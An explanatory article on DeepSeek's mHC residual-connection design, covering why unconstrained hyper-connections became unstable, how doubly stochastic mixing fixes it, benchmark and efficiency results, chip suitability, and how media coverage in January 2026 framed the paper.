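In the 7-billion-parameter model, four streams lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559 and raised the average benchmark score from 70.1 to 71.0. The largest improvement came in a mixture-of-experts model that used 1.3 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. It reached the ordinary model's loss 1.8 times faster, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 41.8 to 47.8. On a version of MMLU, a broad exam, it gained only 1.2 points. Zhu and colleagues left some benchmarks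 out of their averages because their scores swung by more than 20% between neighbouring checkpoints of the same run, which is a reason for caution about any single benchmark gain in this field.

ByteDance found training more stable with hyper-connections than with the ordinary design. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's loss spiked frequently during training, while the version with hyper-connections had no spikes.

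ByteDance continued to develop the idea. In March 2025, *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2025) divided the existing stream into parts instead of copying it, to avoid the extra memory traffic, and kept part of the benefit. In November, *Virtual Width Networks* (2025) described a more general version that made the stream eight times as wide. When ByteDance tested it in a mixture-of-experts model that used 3.3 billion parameters per token, the loss was 0.025 below the ordinary model's early in training and about 0.032 below after 3 trillion tokens.

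### What went wrong at 27 billion parameters

Six weeks later, DeepSeek reported much less stable training. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections for 50,000 steps. Around step 12,000, its loss suddenly rose relative to the mHC version's, and the size of its gradients became erratic. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is the last of the paper's 20 authors.

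They traced the problem to the mixing weights. In an ordinary network, the early values *x*(*l*) reach layer *L* unchanged. With hyper-connections, every sublayer multiplies the streams by its own mixing matrix, so what arrives is

*H*ʳᵉˢ(*L*−1) × … × *H*ʳᵉˢ(*l*+1) × *H*ʳᵉˢ(*l*) × *X*(*l*)

He and colleagues described the same problem in 2016, with the factor λ in place of matrices. ByteDance's design does not limit the product of these matrices.

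To measure the effect, the DeepSeek team multiplied the mixing matrices together and summed each row and column of the result. A row sum is a stream's final value if every stream starts at 1, so the largest row sum measures how much the matrices can amplify a signal going forward through the model. The gradient travels backwards through the same matrices, which swaps rows and columns, so the largest column sum measures how much they can amplify the gradient. Both sums would be exactly 1 in an ordinary residual network, but they peaked at about 3,000 in the 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections.

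This can happen even if each sublayer amplifies the signal only slightly. The model has 30 layers and therefore 60 sublayers. If each sublayer amplified the signal by a factor of 1.14, the total amplification would be 1.14⁶⁰, or roughly 2,600. Reductions compound as well, so a factor of 0.9 per sublayer would leave about 0.2% of the signal after 60 sublayers.

Fixing the mixing matrix so that each stream keeps its own content would remove the problem, but also most of the benefit. In a preliminary experiment, DeepSeek added the learned weights one set at a time. The mixing weights alone lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding the read weights brought the reduction to 0.025, and adding the write weights brought it to 0.027. The split may depend on the order in which DeepSeek added the weights, but exchange between the streams clearly matters.

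Why ByteDance did not see this failure is less clear. Depth and training length can't fully explain it, because ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, slightly more than DeepSeek's, and trained on almost twice as many tokens. DeepSeek's model was larger and used a different architecture, data and learning rate, and the paper doesn't separate the effects of these factors. ByteDance's 3-trillion-token run in November 2025 also didn't use DeepSeek's constraint, and its advantage grew. Unconstrained mixing therefore seems to create a risk of failure that some training runs avoid, even in large models.

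DeepSeek's own run with hyper-connections did not collapse either. It finished, and the resulting model scored well above the ordinary one on benchmarks.

*mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) provides some outside evidence of the instability. Yang and Gao trained small language models of three sizes on two collections of web text. Hyper-connections clearly beat ordinary residual connections at the two smaller sizes but lost their advantage at the largest. On one collection, the validation loss at the largest size was 3.248 with hyper-connections, 3.242 with ordinary residual connections and 3.198 with mHC. The gradients were also much larger with hyper-connections than with mHC.

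The gain of 3,000 comes from multiplying learned weights together, so the instability has no direct connection to the chips. The same weights would produce it on an H100 or any other processor. An unstable run wastes chip time, which hurts a lab more if it has few chips, but American labs training their largest models have the same reason to avoid one.

### Mixing weights that cannot amplify a signal

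Xie and colleagues kept the mixing but restricted the weights. In mHC, every mixing matrix must be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. "Manifold" in the name refers to the set of all such matrices. When *n* = 1, the only such matrix is the number 1, which gives back the ordinary residual connection.

Because the entries in each row are non-negative and sum to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. An average can't be larger than its largest input, so the mixing can't amplify a signal on the forward pass. The columns have the same property, so the mixing can't amplify the gradient on the backward pass either. The column sums also keep the total across all streams the same, because the shares of each old stream that go to the new ones add up to 100%.

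For example, with two streams, the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) turns values of 6 and 0 into 4 and 2. Applying it again gives 10/3 and 8/3. The total stays at 6, and neither stream ever exceeds the larger of the two values from the previous step.

A doubly stochastic matrix also cannot increase the overall length of the signal, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values. Such a matrix is always a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Reordering leaves the length unchanged, and an average of signals of equal length cannot be longer than they are. In mathematical terms, the matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1.

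These guarantees hold across many sublayers because the product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. Its entries are sums of products of non-negative numbers, so none are negative. If every stream holds a 1, the first matrix leaves the values unchanged because its rows sum to 1, and so does the second, so the rows of the product also sum to 1. The same argument works for the columns. The product of sixty such matrices therefore has a gain of exactly 1, even if they all differ.

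A drawback of the constraint is that mixing can make the streams more alike. In the example above, the difference between them shrank from 6 to 2 and then to 2/3. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) separates the streams into their average and the differences between them. The average behaves exactly like the single stream of an ordinary residual network, with each sublayer adding to it and nothing rescaling it. The differences carry whatever the extra streams contribute, and mixing can only preserve or reduce them until a sublayer writes something new. To keep its streams distinct, a model has to learn mixing matrices close to a pure reordering or to no mixing at all.

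DeepSeek also restricted the other weights, though less tightly. Read weights lie between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2, so positive and negative weights can't cancel each other out. The streams can still grow as sublayers add their outputs to them, as in an ordinary network, because the constraint only rules out growth by repeated multiplication.

### Calculating the weights in 20 rounds

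At each sublayer, the model joins a token's four streams into one list (10,240 numbers in the 27-billion-parameter model) and normalises it. It multiplies the list by a table of learned parameters to get 24 numbers: four for reading, four for writing and 16 for mixing. It scales these by learned factors, which start at 0.01 so that the token has little influence early in training, and adds a learned constant to each. Across all sublayers, the 27-billion-parameter model's tables contain about 15 million parameters.

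The 16 mixing numbers can have any value at this point. The model turns them into a nearly doubly stochastic matrix with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which dates from the 1960s. It first replaces each number *a* with e to the power *a*, which makes all of them positive. Then it divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats. Dividing the rows moves the column sums away from 1 again, but by less each time. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds.

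Here is the calculation for a 2 × 2 matrix that starts with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1):

| Stage | First row | Second row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Round 1, after columns | 0.800, 0.500 | 0.200, 0.500 | 1, 1 |
| Round 1, after rows | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.286, 0.714 | 0.901, 1.099 |
| End of round 2 | 0.661, 0.339 | 0.328, 0.672 | 0.989, 1.011 |
| End of round 3 | 0.666, 0.334 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.999, 1.001 |
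| Limit | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 |

The error in the column sums falls to about a ninth in each round, so 20 rounds are far more than this matrix needs.

### Why the measured gain is still 1.6

With exact doubly stochastic matrices, the gain over all 60 sublayers would be 1. DeepSeek measured a maximum of about 1.6 in its 27-billion-parameter mHC model. The gain exceeds 1 because the algorithm stops after 20 rounds, before the matrices are exact. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so the row sums are correct and the forward signal keeps its size. The column sums can still be slightly off, which affects the gradient, and these errors compound like the gains in ordinary hyper-connections. A total gain of 1.6 is an average increase of only 0.8% per sublayer.

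Convergence is slowest for matrices that keep the streams most distinct, and some need many more rounds than the one in the table. Close to the limit, each round multiplies the error by the square of the limit matrix's second-largest singular value, according to *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix like the one in the table, that singular value is the factor by which the matrix shrinks the difference between the streams. It is 1/3 in the example, so the error falls to about a ninth in each round. For a limit with rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), it is 0.98, whose square is 0.96, so twenty rounds would remove only a little over half of the error.

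Yang and Gao give a more extreme case with three streams. The starting matrix has rows (½, α, α), (½, α, α) and (α, 1, 1), where α is 10⁻¹³. The limit is almost exactly (½, ¼, ¼), (½, ¼, ¼) and (0, ½, ½). But after 20 rounds, the first two rows are still about (0.91, 0.045, 0.045), and the first column adds up to 1.8.

Such uneven matrices occur in practice because taking exponentials turns moderate differences into huge ones. In an mHC model they trained, the largest entry was at least 10¹³ times the smallest in about 28% of the algorithm's input matrices. The column sums of single matrices were off by up to 100%. Over 24 layers the error reached 220%, a gain of 3.2, which is twice DeepSeek's figure even though this network had fewer layers.

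The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek averaged its figure over all the tokens of a selected sequence, so the gain for individual tokens may have been higher than 1.6. Either number is about a thousand times smaller than the 3,000 that DeepSeek measured for hyper-connections. DeepSeek also found that gradient size in its mHC run stayed about as steady as in the ordinary model. The remaining error seems to be more a flaw in the guarantee than a practical problem at this depth, although it could matter in much deeper networks.

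It is also avoidable. Four streams can be ordered in only 24 ways, so Yang and Gao had the model learn 24 weights and build each mixing matrix as a weighted average of the 24 reorderings. The result is exactly doubly stochastic without any rounds. Their models reached about the same loss as with mHC. But the number of orderings grows very quickly, and eight streams would have 40,320.

### DeepSeek's experiments

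Xie and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models based on V3's design, with four streams for both hyper-connections and mHC:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.6 billion | 12 | 39 billion |
| 9 billion | 1.7 billion | 18 | 105 billion |
| 27 billion | 4.1 billion | 30 | 262 billion |
| 3 billion, long run | 0.6 billion | 12 | 1.05 trillion |

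These are small experiments by the standards of a leading lab. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 27-billion-parameter model took about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a five-hundredth of what V3 took. At the speed DeepSeek measured for V3, its cluster of 2,048 H800s could have trained that model in under three hours, though a smaller model would probably run less efficiently. The long run used even less compute, despite its trillion tokens, because its model is so small.

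The 27-billion-parameter mHC model finished training with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. Because the loss is an average negative logarithm, mHC gave the correct next token a probability about 2% higher on average (e⁰·⁰²¹ ≈ 1.021), for instance 51% instead of 50%. The improvement is similar to those ByteDance had reported for hyper-connections. DeepSeek reported that mHC increased training time by 6.7%.

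DeepSeek also tested the three 27-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | Reading with some arithmetic | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
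| MATH | Competition maths | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

mHC beat the ordinary model on all eight, by between 1 and 7.2 points. But most of that gain already came with hyper-connections, despite their unstable training. They account for 3.6 of the 4.5 points by which the average rose, or about 80%. On BBH, they account for 5.1 of the 7.2 points.

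The performance differences between hyper-connections and mHC are small, and hyper-connections did slightly better on MATH. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek develops mHC AI architecture to boost model performance* (2026) therefore overstated the result when it reported that the mHC models did better than the hyper-connections models on all eight benchmarks.

Several of these differences could be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, more than twice mHC's lead over hyper-connections on that test. DeepSeek reported one run of each design, and a second run with different random starting parameters would have given somewhat different scores. The leads of 2.1 points on BBH and 2.3 on DROP are more convincing. The main argument for mHC over hyper-connections is its stability, which should matter more in a long and expensive run than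 in an experiment of this size.

DeepSeek compared the loss of mHC and ordinary models at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters to see how mHC's advantage changes with scale. The advantage shrank slightly as the models grew, which the paper describes as "only marginal attenuation". DeepSeek also tracked this advantage during the trillion-token run and concluded that the method works at large scale.

Three model sizes are weak evidence for a trend. The largest of these models used about 45 times as much compute as the smallest, and V3 used more than 500 times as much as the largest. A slight decline over the tested range could become considerable in a full-sized model, or it could level off. Xie and colleagues wrote that large-scale training runs inside the company supported their conclusion, but they published no figures from those runs.

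## What mHC costs and saves in compute, memory and communication

mHC makes every training step slower. It adds almost no arithmetic, but the chips have to move more data through their memory, keep more of it for later and send more of it to one another. In return the model reaches a lower loss, so the method is efficient only if that improvement is worth more than the extra time. DeepSeek didn't describe it as a way to save resources. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the models in which it later used mHC, the company credits new attention methods with the savings and says it added mHC "to strengthen modeling capability".

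### 34 numbers moved instead of 3

mHC adds under half a percent to the computation in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model. If one stream is C numbers wide, four streams hold 4C numbers per token. To calculate its 24 weights, a sublayer multiplies these 4C numbers by a table with 24 columns, which takes 96C multiplications. Combining the streams into one input takes another 4C, spreading the output over the streams takes 4C, and mixing them takes 16C. With about as many additions, the total is 240C operations. In this model, C is 2,560 and there are 60 sublayers, so mHC adds 37 million operations per token to the roughly 8.3 billion the model needs to make a prediction. *xHC* (2026), which extends mHC to more streams, puts mHC's increase at 0.6% for a 10-billion-parameter model.

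Memory traffic grows far more. An ordinary residual connection reads two lists of C numbers, the stream and the sublayer's output, and writes their sum, so it moves 3C numbers per token. Xie and colleagues counted the same traffic for hyper-connections without any optimisation. With four streams, and leaving out the few dozen weights themselves, it comes to:

| Step in each sublayer | Numbers read | Numbers written |
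|---|---|---|
| Calculate the weights | 4C | – |
| Combine the streams into one input | 4C | C |
| Spread the output over the streams | C | 4C |
| Mix the old streams | 4C | 4C |
| Add the last two results together | 8C | 4C |
| Total | 21C | 13C |

The total is 34C, more than eleven times the ordinary 3C. For n streams the total is (8n + 2)C, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of streams. The count covers only the forward pass and excludes reads and writes by attention and the experts.

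DeepSeek stores the streams as 16-bit numbers, so 34C numbers take up 68C bytes. The chip therefore does about 3.5 operations for every byte it moves. An H100 could do 295 in the time it takes to move one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle for nearly all of these steps.

The overhead also explains why DeepSeek stopped at four streams. With 16, a sublayer would calculate 288 weights from 16C numbers, which takes 48 times as many multiplications as with four, and the unoptimised traffic would reach 130C. In *xHC*, increasing the streams in a small mHC model from four to 16 required 32% more training operations and lowered the loss by only 0.006.

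### Fewer trips through memory

DeepSeek's first remedy was to combine steps. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which reads its inputs from memory and writes its results back. If two consecutive steps run as separate kernels, the first writes its result to memory and the second has to read it back. A fused kernel does both steps while the data is still on the chip.

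The last three steps in the table are well suited to kernel fusion. Together they read 13C numbers and write 12C, mostly because the mixed streams and the spread-out output are written to memory only for the next kernel to read and add them. DeepSeek's fused kernel reads the four old streams and the sublayer's output once (5C) and writes the four new streams once (4C). This lowers the total from 34C to 18C, still six times the traffic of an ordinary residual connection.

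The engineers also moved a division to a later step. As defined, mHC normalises the four streams by dividing all 4C numbers by a measure of their overall size, and then calculates the weights. Dividing the 24 results afterwards instead gives the same answer and lets the kernel measure the size and do the multiplication in one pass over the data.

mHC runs 20 rounds of the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm to make the mixing weights nearly doubly stochastic. The rounds need little arithmetic because each matrix has only 16 entries, but they have to run one after another, for every token at every sublayer. DeepSeek put all 20 in a single kernel and recalculates the intermediate rounds on the chip during the backward pass. Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, replaced the rounds with Newton's method, which needs far fewer steps because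 a 4 × 4 problem has only three unknowns. At large batch sizes, their version ran this step more than 20 times faster than open-source implementations, but they didn't compare it with the kernel DeepSeek used in its training runs.

By a rough calculation, fusing the kernels cuts the time that hyper-connections' extra memory traffic adds to the forward pass from 7.5% to 3.6%. In a model of V3's size, with C = 7,168 and 122 sublayers, the forward pass takes about 83 billion operations per token, which would take one H800 216 microseconds at the speed DeepSeek measured for V3. Unoptimised hyper-connections would move an extra 54 megabytes per token, which takes 16 microseconds at the chip's rated memory speed. Fused kernels reduce the extra traffic to 26 megabytes. Both percentages are on the low side because real kernels don't reach the rated speed.

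The relative overhead is larger for small models, because traffic grows with the width of the stream while most of the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. The same calculation for the 27-billion-parameter model gives an overhead of 13% without fusion and about 6% with it.

### Recalculating instead of storing

The backward pass needs many of the forward pass's intermediate results, so the chips have to store them until it runs. Four streams take four times as much space as one. If the 27-billion-parameter model kept all four at each of its 60 sublayers, they would occupy 1.2 megabytes per token, or 5 gigabytes for a training sequence of 4,096 tokens.

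DeepSeek instead discards most of these results and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. It divides the sublayers into blocks and saves the four streams only at the start of each block. It also saves the output of every sublayer, so it can rebuild the streams by repeating only the mHC steps, which take little compute, and doesn't have to run attention or the experts again.

The size of the blocks involves a trade-off. Long blocks need fewer saved starting points, but more temporary space while the chip rebuilds one of them. For L sublayers in blocks of *b*, the memory per token is

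*n*C × (L/*b*, rounded up) + (*n* + 2)C × *b*

The first term is the memory for the starting points, and the second is the temporary space, which holds the *n* streams, the sublayer's input and a normalised copy of that input for each sublayer in the block. The total is smallest when *b* is about √(*n*L/(*n* + 2)). With four streams and 60 sublayers, this is √40, or about 6. Blocks of six sublayers need 76C numbers per token, compared with 246C if every sublayer were its own block.

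A block can't span two pipeline stages, because the stages run on different chips. Xie and colleagues found that the best block size was usually close to the number of layers in a stage, so they made each stage one block. With V3's 122 sublayers and 16 stages, for example, the formula gives a block size of nine sublayers, and a stage contains seven or eight.

Rerunning the mHC steps in the backward pass reduces the memory capacity needed but uses more memory bandwidth, because the chips have already run those steps once in the forward pass.

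### Four times the data between pipeline stages

At the end of each pipeline stage, the chip sends the residual stream to the chip that holds the next layers. With mHC, it sends four streams instead of one. For a model of V3's width and a batch of 4,096 tokens, this increases the transfer from 59 to 235 megabytes. Over V3's network between machines, at about 40 gigabytes per second, the transfer would take 5.9 milliseconds instead of 1.5. The backward pass sends the same amount in the other direction.

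This is a moderate increase for a mixture-of-experts model, which already sends a lot of data over that network. In V3, sending this many tokens to their experts and back takes up to 8.8 milliseconds per layer, or about 35 for the four layers of a stage, so the extra 4.4 milliseconds add about 12%. But if the chips had to wait for the extra transfers in both directions, training would take roughly 5% longer, a slowdown as serious as the one caused by the memory traffic that remains after fusion.

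DeepSeek therefore extended DualPipe, the schedule it had developed for V3 to overlap communication with calculation. A chip can't send data to the next stage until it has merged the last sublayer's output into the four streams. The new schedule gives this merging step in the feed-forward sublayers priority over other work. DeepSeek also stopped using kernels that occupy the processing units for long stretches during attention, because higher-priority work would have had to wait for them. Since each stage keeps its own copy of its starting streams, it can rebuild its intermediate results without waiting for data from another chip.

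### What the 6.7% measures

Xie and colleagues report that, with all three remedies in place, training a model with four-stream mHC takes 6.7% longer than training one without mHC. They didn't publish the overhead of unoptimised hyper-connections, so it is unclear how much time the remedies saved. If V3's main training had taken 6.7% longer, it would have used another 178,000 H800-hours, which would have cost $357,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price.

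*DeepSeek-V4* repeats the number but defines it more narrowly, as "6.7% of the overlapped 1F1B pipeline stage". 1F1B ("one forward, one backward") is the steady part of a training step, when every chip is working on one micro-batch in each direction. It excludes the time spent filling and emptying the pipeline and the parameter update at the end of the step. The overhead for a whole run could be lower than 6.7%, because mHC hardly affects the parameter update. It could also be higher, because less other work can overlap with the communication while the pipeline is filling. DeepSeek didn't give the model size or the number of chips for this measurement in either publication.

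Measurements from outside DeepSeek are mostly higher than its own. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that an efficient implementation of mHC increased training time by 7% to 27%, although it increased the number of operations by less than 1%. DeepSeek's figure is just below that range, which is plausible for a large model and a team that specialises in low-level code. A lab that downloads an mHC implementation and trains a small model should expect a larger increase in training time.

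Zhang and colleagues also showed that mHC would be slow even without the doubly stochastic constraint. A version without any mixing between the streams still moves 18C numbers per sublayer, because the fused kernel has to read and write all four streams. Their own design, SimpleHC, drops the mixing and calculates the read and write weights for four sublayers at once, so it needs the full set of streams less often. This halves the traffic to 9C. At the largest width they tested, SimpleHC added 22.5% to training time in PyTorch, the standard programming library, and 2.4% with specialised kernels.

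### Does the lower loss pay for the extra time?

The 27-billion-parameter mHC model finished with a loss 0.021 below the ordinary model's. To compare this with the extra time, one has to convert it into compute, using a scaling law that describes how the loss falls as a lab spends more:

loss = E + A × (compute)^(−*a*)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The rest is the reducible loss, R. If a lab multiplies its compute by *k*, R shrinks by a factor of *k*^(−*a*). To lower its loss by 0.021, the ordinary model would therefore need *k* times as much compute, where

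*k* = (R / (R − 0.021))^(1/*a*)

Xie and colleagues published neither the ordinary model's loss nor a scaling law, so the constants have to come from another lab's models and the result is only an illustration. One suitable source is the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The team trained ordinary mixture-of-experts models of five sizes and fitted the curve

loss = 1.891 × (compute)^(−0.057)

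with compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. This curve has no E, so R is the whole loss. At 5.6 units, near the top of the range they tested, the loss is 1.714 and

*k* = (1.714 / 1.693)^(1/0.057) ≈ 1.24

The ordinary model would need about 24% more compute to match the mHC model's loss. Each mHC step takes 6.7% longer, so the ordinary model would need about 1.16 times as much chip time (1.24 ÷ 1.067). A lab using mHC could therefore reach the ordinary model's loss with about 14% less chip time. If it trained on the same amount of text as before, it would get a better model but use 6.7% more chip time.

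DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter run used about 75 of these units. If Moonshot's curve held at that scale, the loss would be 1.48, *k* would be 1.29 and the net gain would be 1.20. DeepSeek's tests suggest that the advantage in loss shrinks slightly as models grow, which would lower the estimate for a full-sized model further.

R and *a* have to come from the same fit. *xHC* gives a scaling law with an irreducible term, E, of 0.72. Subtracting E from 1.714 while keeping Moonshot's exponent would raise *k* to 1.45, which would be wrong because a curve with an irreducible term needs a larger exponent to match the same data. An exponent of about 0.098 gives the same slope at this point and brings *k* back to 1.24.

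The estimate is more sensitive to the overhead. The lab would gain nothing if mHC added 24% to training time, and would lose slightly at 27%, the worst case that Zhang and colleagues measured. DeepSeek's work on kernels and scheduling is therefore a large part of what makes the method worthwhile.

### Gains measured in 2026

Moonshot also trained a version of mHC at all five sizes, as a comparison for its own method. The team labelled it "mHC(-lite)", after the variant by Yang and Gao that builds its mixing matrices from reorderings. Applying the same exponent to those losses gives:

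| Parameters in use | Loss, ordinary | Loss, mHC(-lite) | Compute-equivalent gain | After 6.7% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 1.931 | 1.906 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 241 million | 1.895 | 1.869 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 296 million | 1.829 | 1.807 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| 436 million | 1.766 | 1.747 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| 528 million | 1.719 | 1.694 | 1.29 | 1.21 |

The improvement in loss ranges from 0.019 to 0.026, with no clear trend, and DeepSeek's 0.021 falls within that range. Moonshot had no reason to favor a competitor's method, and it tuned the learning rates and other settings for the ordinary model. These models are small, though, and the largest used about a thirteenth of the compute of DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter run.

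*xHC* provides a second estimate. Its developers trained four models of each design and found that, to reach the same loss, the ordinary design needed 1.50 times as much compute as xHC, and mHC needed 1.19 times as much. Dividing the two ratios suggests that the ordinary design needs about 1.26 times as much compute as mHC. This figure is approximate because the developers measured the two ratios at different losses, and the models were again small. It still agrees with the estimate from Moonshot's curve, which came from different training data and a different fit. Both estimates compare operations and leave out the extra time mHC takes, which reduces the gain.

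Moonshot's method, attention residuals, improves the same part of the model differently. Each layer takes an average of all earlier layers' outputs, using learned weights. The full version has to keep all those outputs available and send them between pipeline stages, so Moonshot also made a version that stores and sends less. It adds up the outputs within each of about eight blocks and averages over the blocks. *Attention Residuals* reports a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 for this version and an overhead of less than 4% when the model is split into pipeline stages, which makes the net gain at least 1.20.

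That is slightly better than mHC, but the difference is within the uncertainty of both estimates. Moonshot lists memory traffic as 5.5C for its block version and 34C for mHC, but the actual gap is smaller because 34C is the count before DeepSeek fused its kernels. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another language model, a simple implementation of full attention residuals has to save three times as many intermediate results as usual. The developers avoided this by recalculating the attention outputs instead of storing them.

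Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, a survey of the changes in a later Moonshot model, describes attention residuals as the only new component that isn't an "efficiency tweak" and compares them to mHC in DeepSeek-V4. That fairly describes how the labs use these methods. By the estimates above, mHC saves perhaps a seventh of the chip time needed to reach a given quality, but DeepSeek's stated aim was a more capable model. mHC also doesn't make the finished model cheaper to run, because the four streams add memory traffic during inference too.

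### What the H800 and the H20 were short of

mHC gives a lab the equivalent of about 24% more arithmetic and uses extra memory bandwidth and pipeline communication to get it. A chip is well suited to this exchange if it has little arithmetic speed and plenty of bandwidth.

The H800 differed from the H100 only in its slower links inside each machine, so mHC's extra memory traffic takes the same share of the time on both. In V3's layout, data between pipeline stages travels over the network between machines, which Nvidia hadn't slowed. mHC would therefore have slowed training on DeepSeek's H800s about as much as on an American lab's H100s. If neighbouring stages had been inside the same machine, mHC would have sent four times as much data over the links that Nvidia had slowed. In either layout, mHC does nothing to compensate for the H800's slower links, whereas V3's engineers had worked to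 reduce communication.

The H20 suits mHC much better than the H800 does, because its arithmetic is slower and its memory is faster. For a model of V3's size, at the same utilisation, the forward pass would take an H20 about 1,450 microseconds per token. The extra 26 megabytes of memory traffic would take under 7 microseconds, or about 0.5% of that time, compared with 3.6% on the H800. The transfers between stages would also be easier to hide behind the slower calculations. A lab training on H20s could therefore keep most of the 1.24.

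This match is weak evidence that DeepSeek designed mHC for the H20. Every training run for which DeepSeek had published chip-hours by then used H800s, and the H20's low arithmetic speed made it a poor choice for training. Other chips with fast memory also reduce mHC's overhead. The H200's memory would lower the memory overhead from 3.6% to about 2.5%, and American labs could buy the H200 freely.

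The US had also moved towards restricting memory bandwidth, with the memory rule of December 2024 and the H20 restriction of April 2025. A lab that expected to train on chips with slow memory would have had reason to avoid mHC, or at least to use fewer streams.

Moonshot hit a similar limit with the full version of attention residuals. *Attention Residuals* identifies communication between pipeline stages as the method's main overhead, ahead of memory bandwidth, and the team expected faster links in future hardware to make the full version practical. They attributed the problem to how labs currently divide large models among chips, which US labs do in much the same way.

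## January 2026: how Bloomberg and others presented the paper

In the first week of January 2026, Bloomberg presented the mHC paper as part of China's response to a shortage of Nvidia chips, while some technology sites described it as an engineering advance and didn't mention export rules. Other outlets then rewrote Bloomberg's account, and some turned its cautious wording into claims that neither Bloomberg nor DeepSeek had made.

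### Which outlets wrote about chips

Bloomberg's story, which The Star in Malaysia also ran as *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency*, presented the paper in its first sentence as an example of the Chinese industry's effort to compete with OpenAI "despite a lack of free access to Nvidia Corp chips". Further down, it reported that US restrictions had forced Chinese researchers to use unconventional methods.

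The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, opened its first story by describing mHC as part of DeepSeek's attempt to make its models more cost-effective and keep up with "better-funded US rivals with deeper access to computing power" (reproduced in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with paper signalling push to train bigger models*, 2026). This emphasis on money makes a weaker claim than Bloomberg's, because richer companies would have more computing power even without export rules.

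The restrictions did come up in the newspaper's mid-January follow-up, which The Star reprinted as *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release*. Zhang Ruiwang, an information systems architect in Beijing, linked DeepSeek's recent papers to China's limited access to advanced chips, which Zhang attributed to both geopolitics and domestic production problems. According to the article, AI developers everywhere were also short of memory chips.

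Zhang was commenting on several papers at once, and the argument fits Engram, a method DeepSeek had published that week, better than it fits mHC. Engram lets a model have many more parameters without needing more of the fast memory attached to each processor. The US had restricted sales of this kind of memory to China in December 2024. mHC, by contrast, makes a model use more memory during training.

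SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, covered mHC on 1 January as an engineering story, explaining gradients and residual connections without mentioning chip politics. The article misstated mHC's overhead as 6.27%, when the figure in the paper is 6.7%, and dated hyper-connections to "last September", a year too late.

The Dutch site Techzine also ignored the export rules. It suggested in *DeepSeek breakthrough gives LLMs the highways it has long needed* that mHC might help good models run on local devices or modest hardware, but mHC doesn't make a finished model cheaper to run. Techzine also pointed out that outsiders don't know exactly how GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Claude 4.5 work, so OpenAI, Google or Anthropic may already have had something similar. If so, mHC would be better evidence of DeepSeek's willingness to publish than of a specifically Chinese approach to design.

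On 2 January, Business Insider's *China's DeepSeek kicked off 2026 with a new AI training method* (2026) quoted two industry analysts. One of them, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, called mHC a "striking breakthrough" and said DeepSeek could "once again, bypass compute bottlenecks and unlock leaps in intelligence". The paper's results are more modest, and ByteDance's hyper-connections had already produced most of the benchmark improvement.

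Sun was more accurate about cost, telling Business Insider that the method might make training slightly more expensive but could deliver much better performance, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. The other analyst, Lian Jye Su of Omdia, was more interested in DeepSeek's decision to publish and saw it as a sign of new confidence in the Chinese AI industry.

Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's paper latest evidence AI muscle head era coming to end* (2026) cited mHC as evidence that the industry's habit of solving every problem with more chips, power and debt was coming to an end. The firm's other reasons included doubts among investors and local opposition to data centres. It also argued that the US had deprived China of Nvidia's best chips "until recently", which gave DeepSeek an incentive to develop architectures that need less compute.

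The words "until recently" refer to President Trump's announcement in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Bloomberg's story did not mention the announcement. No sales had followed by late February.

### "Computational and energy demands"

Bloomberg reported that the authors had designed mHC to make models easier to scale and to lower the "computational and energy demands" of training them. The part about scalability is accurate, but Xie and colleagues made no claim about electricity. Their paper uses the word "energy" only in the phrase "signal energy", which refers to the size of the numbers passing through the model's layers.

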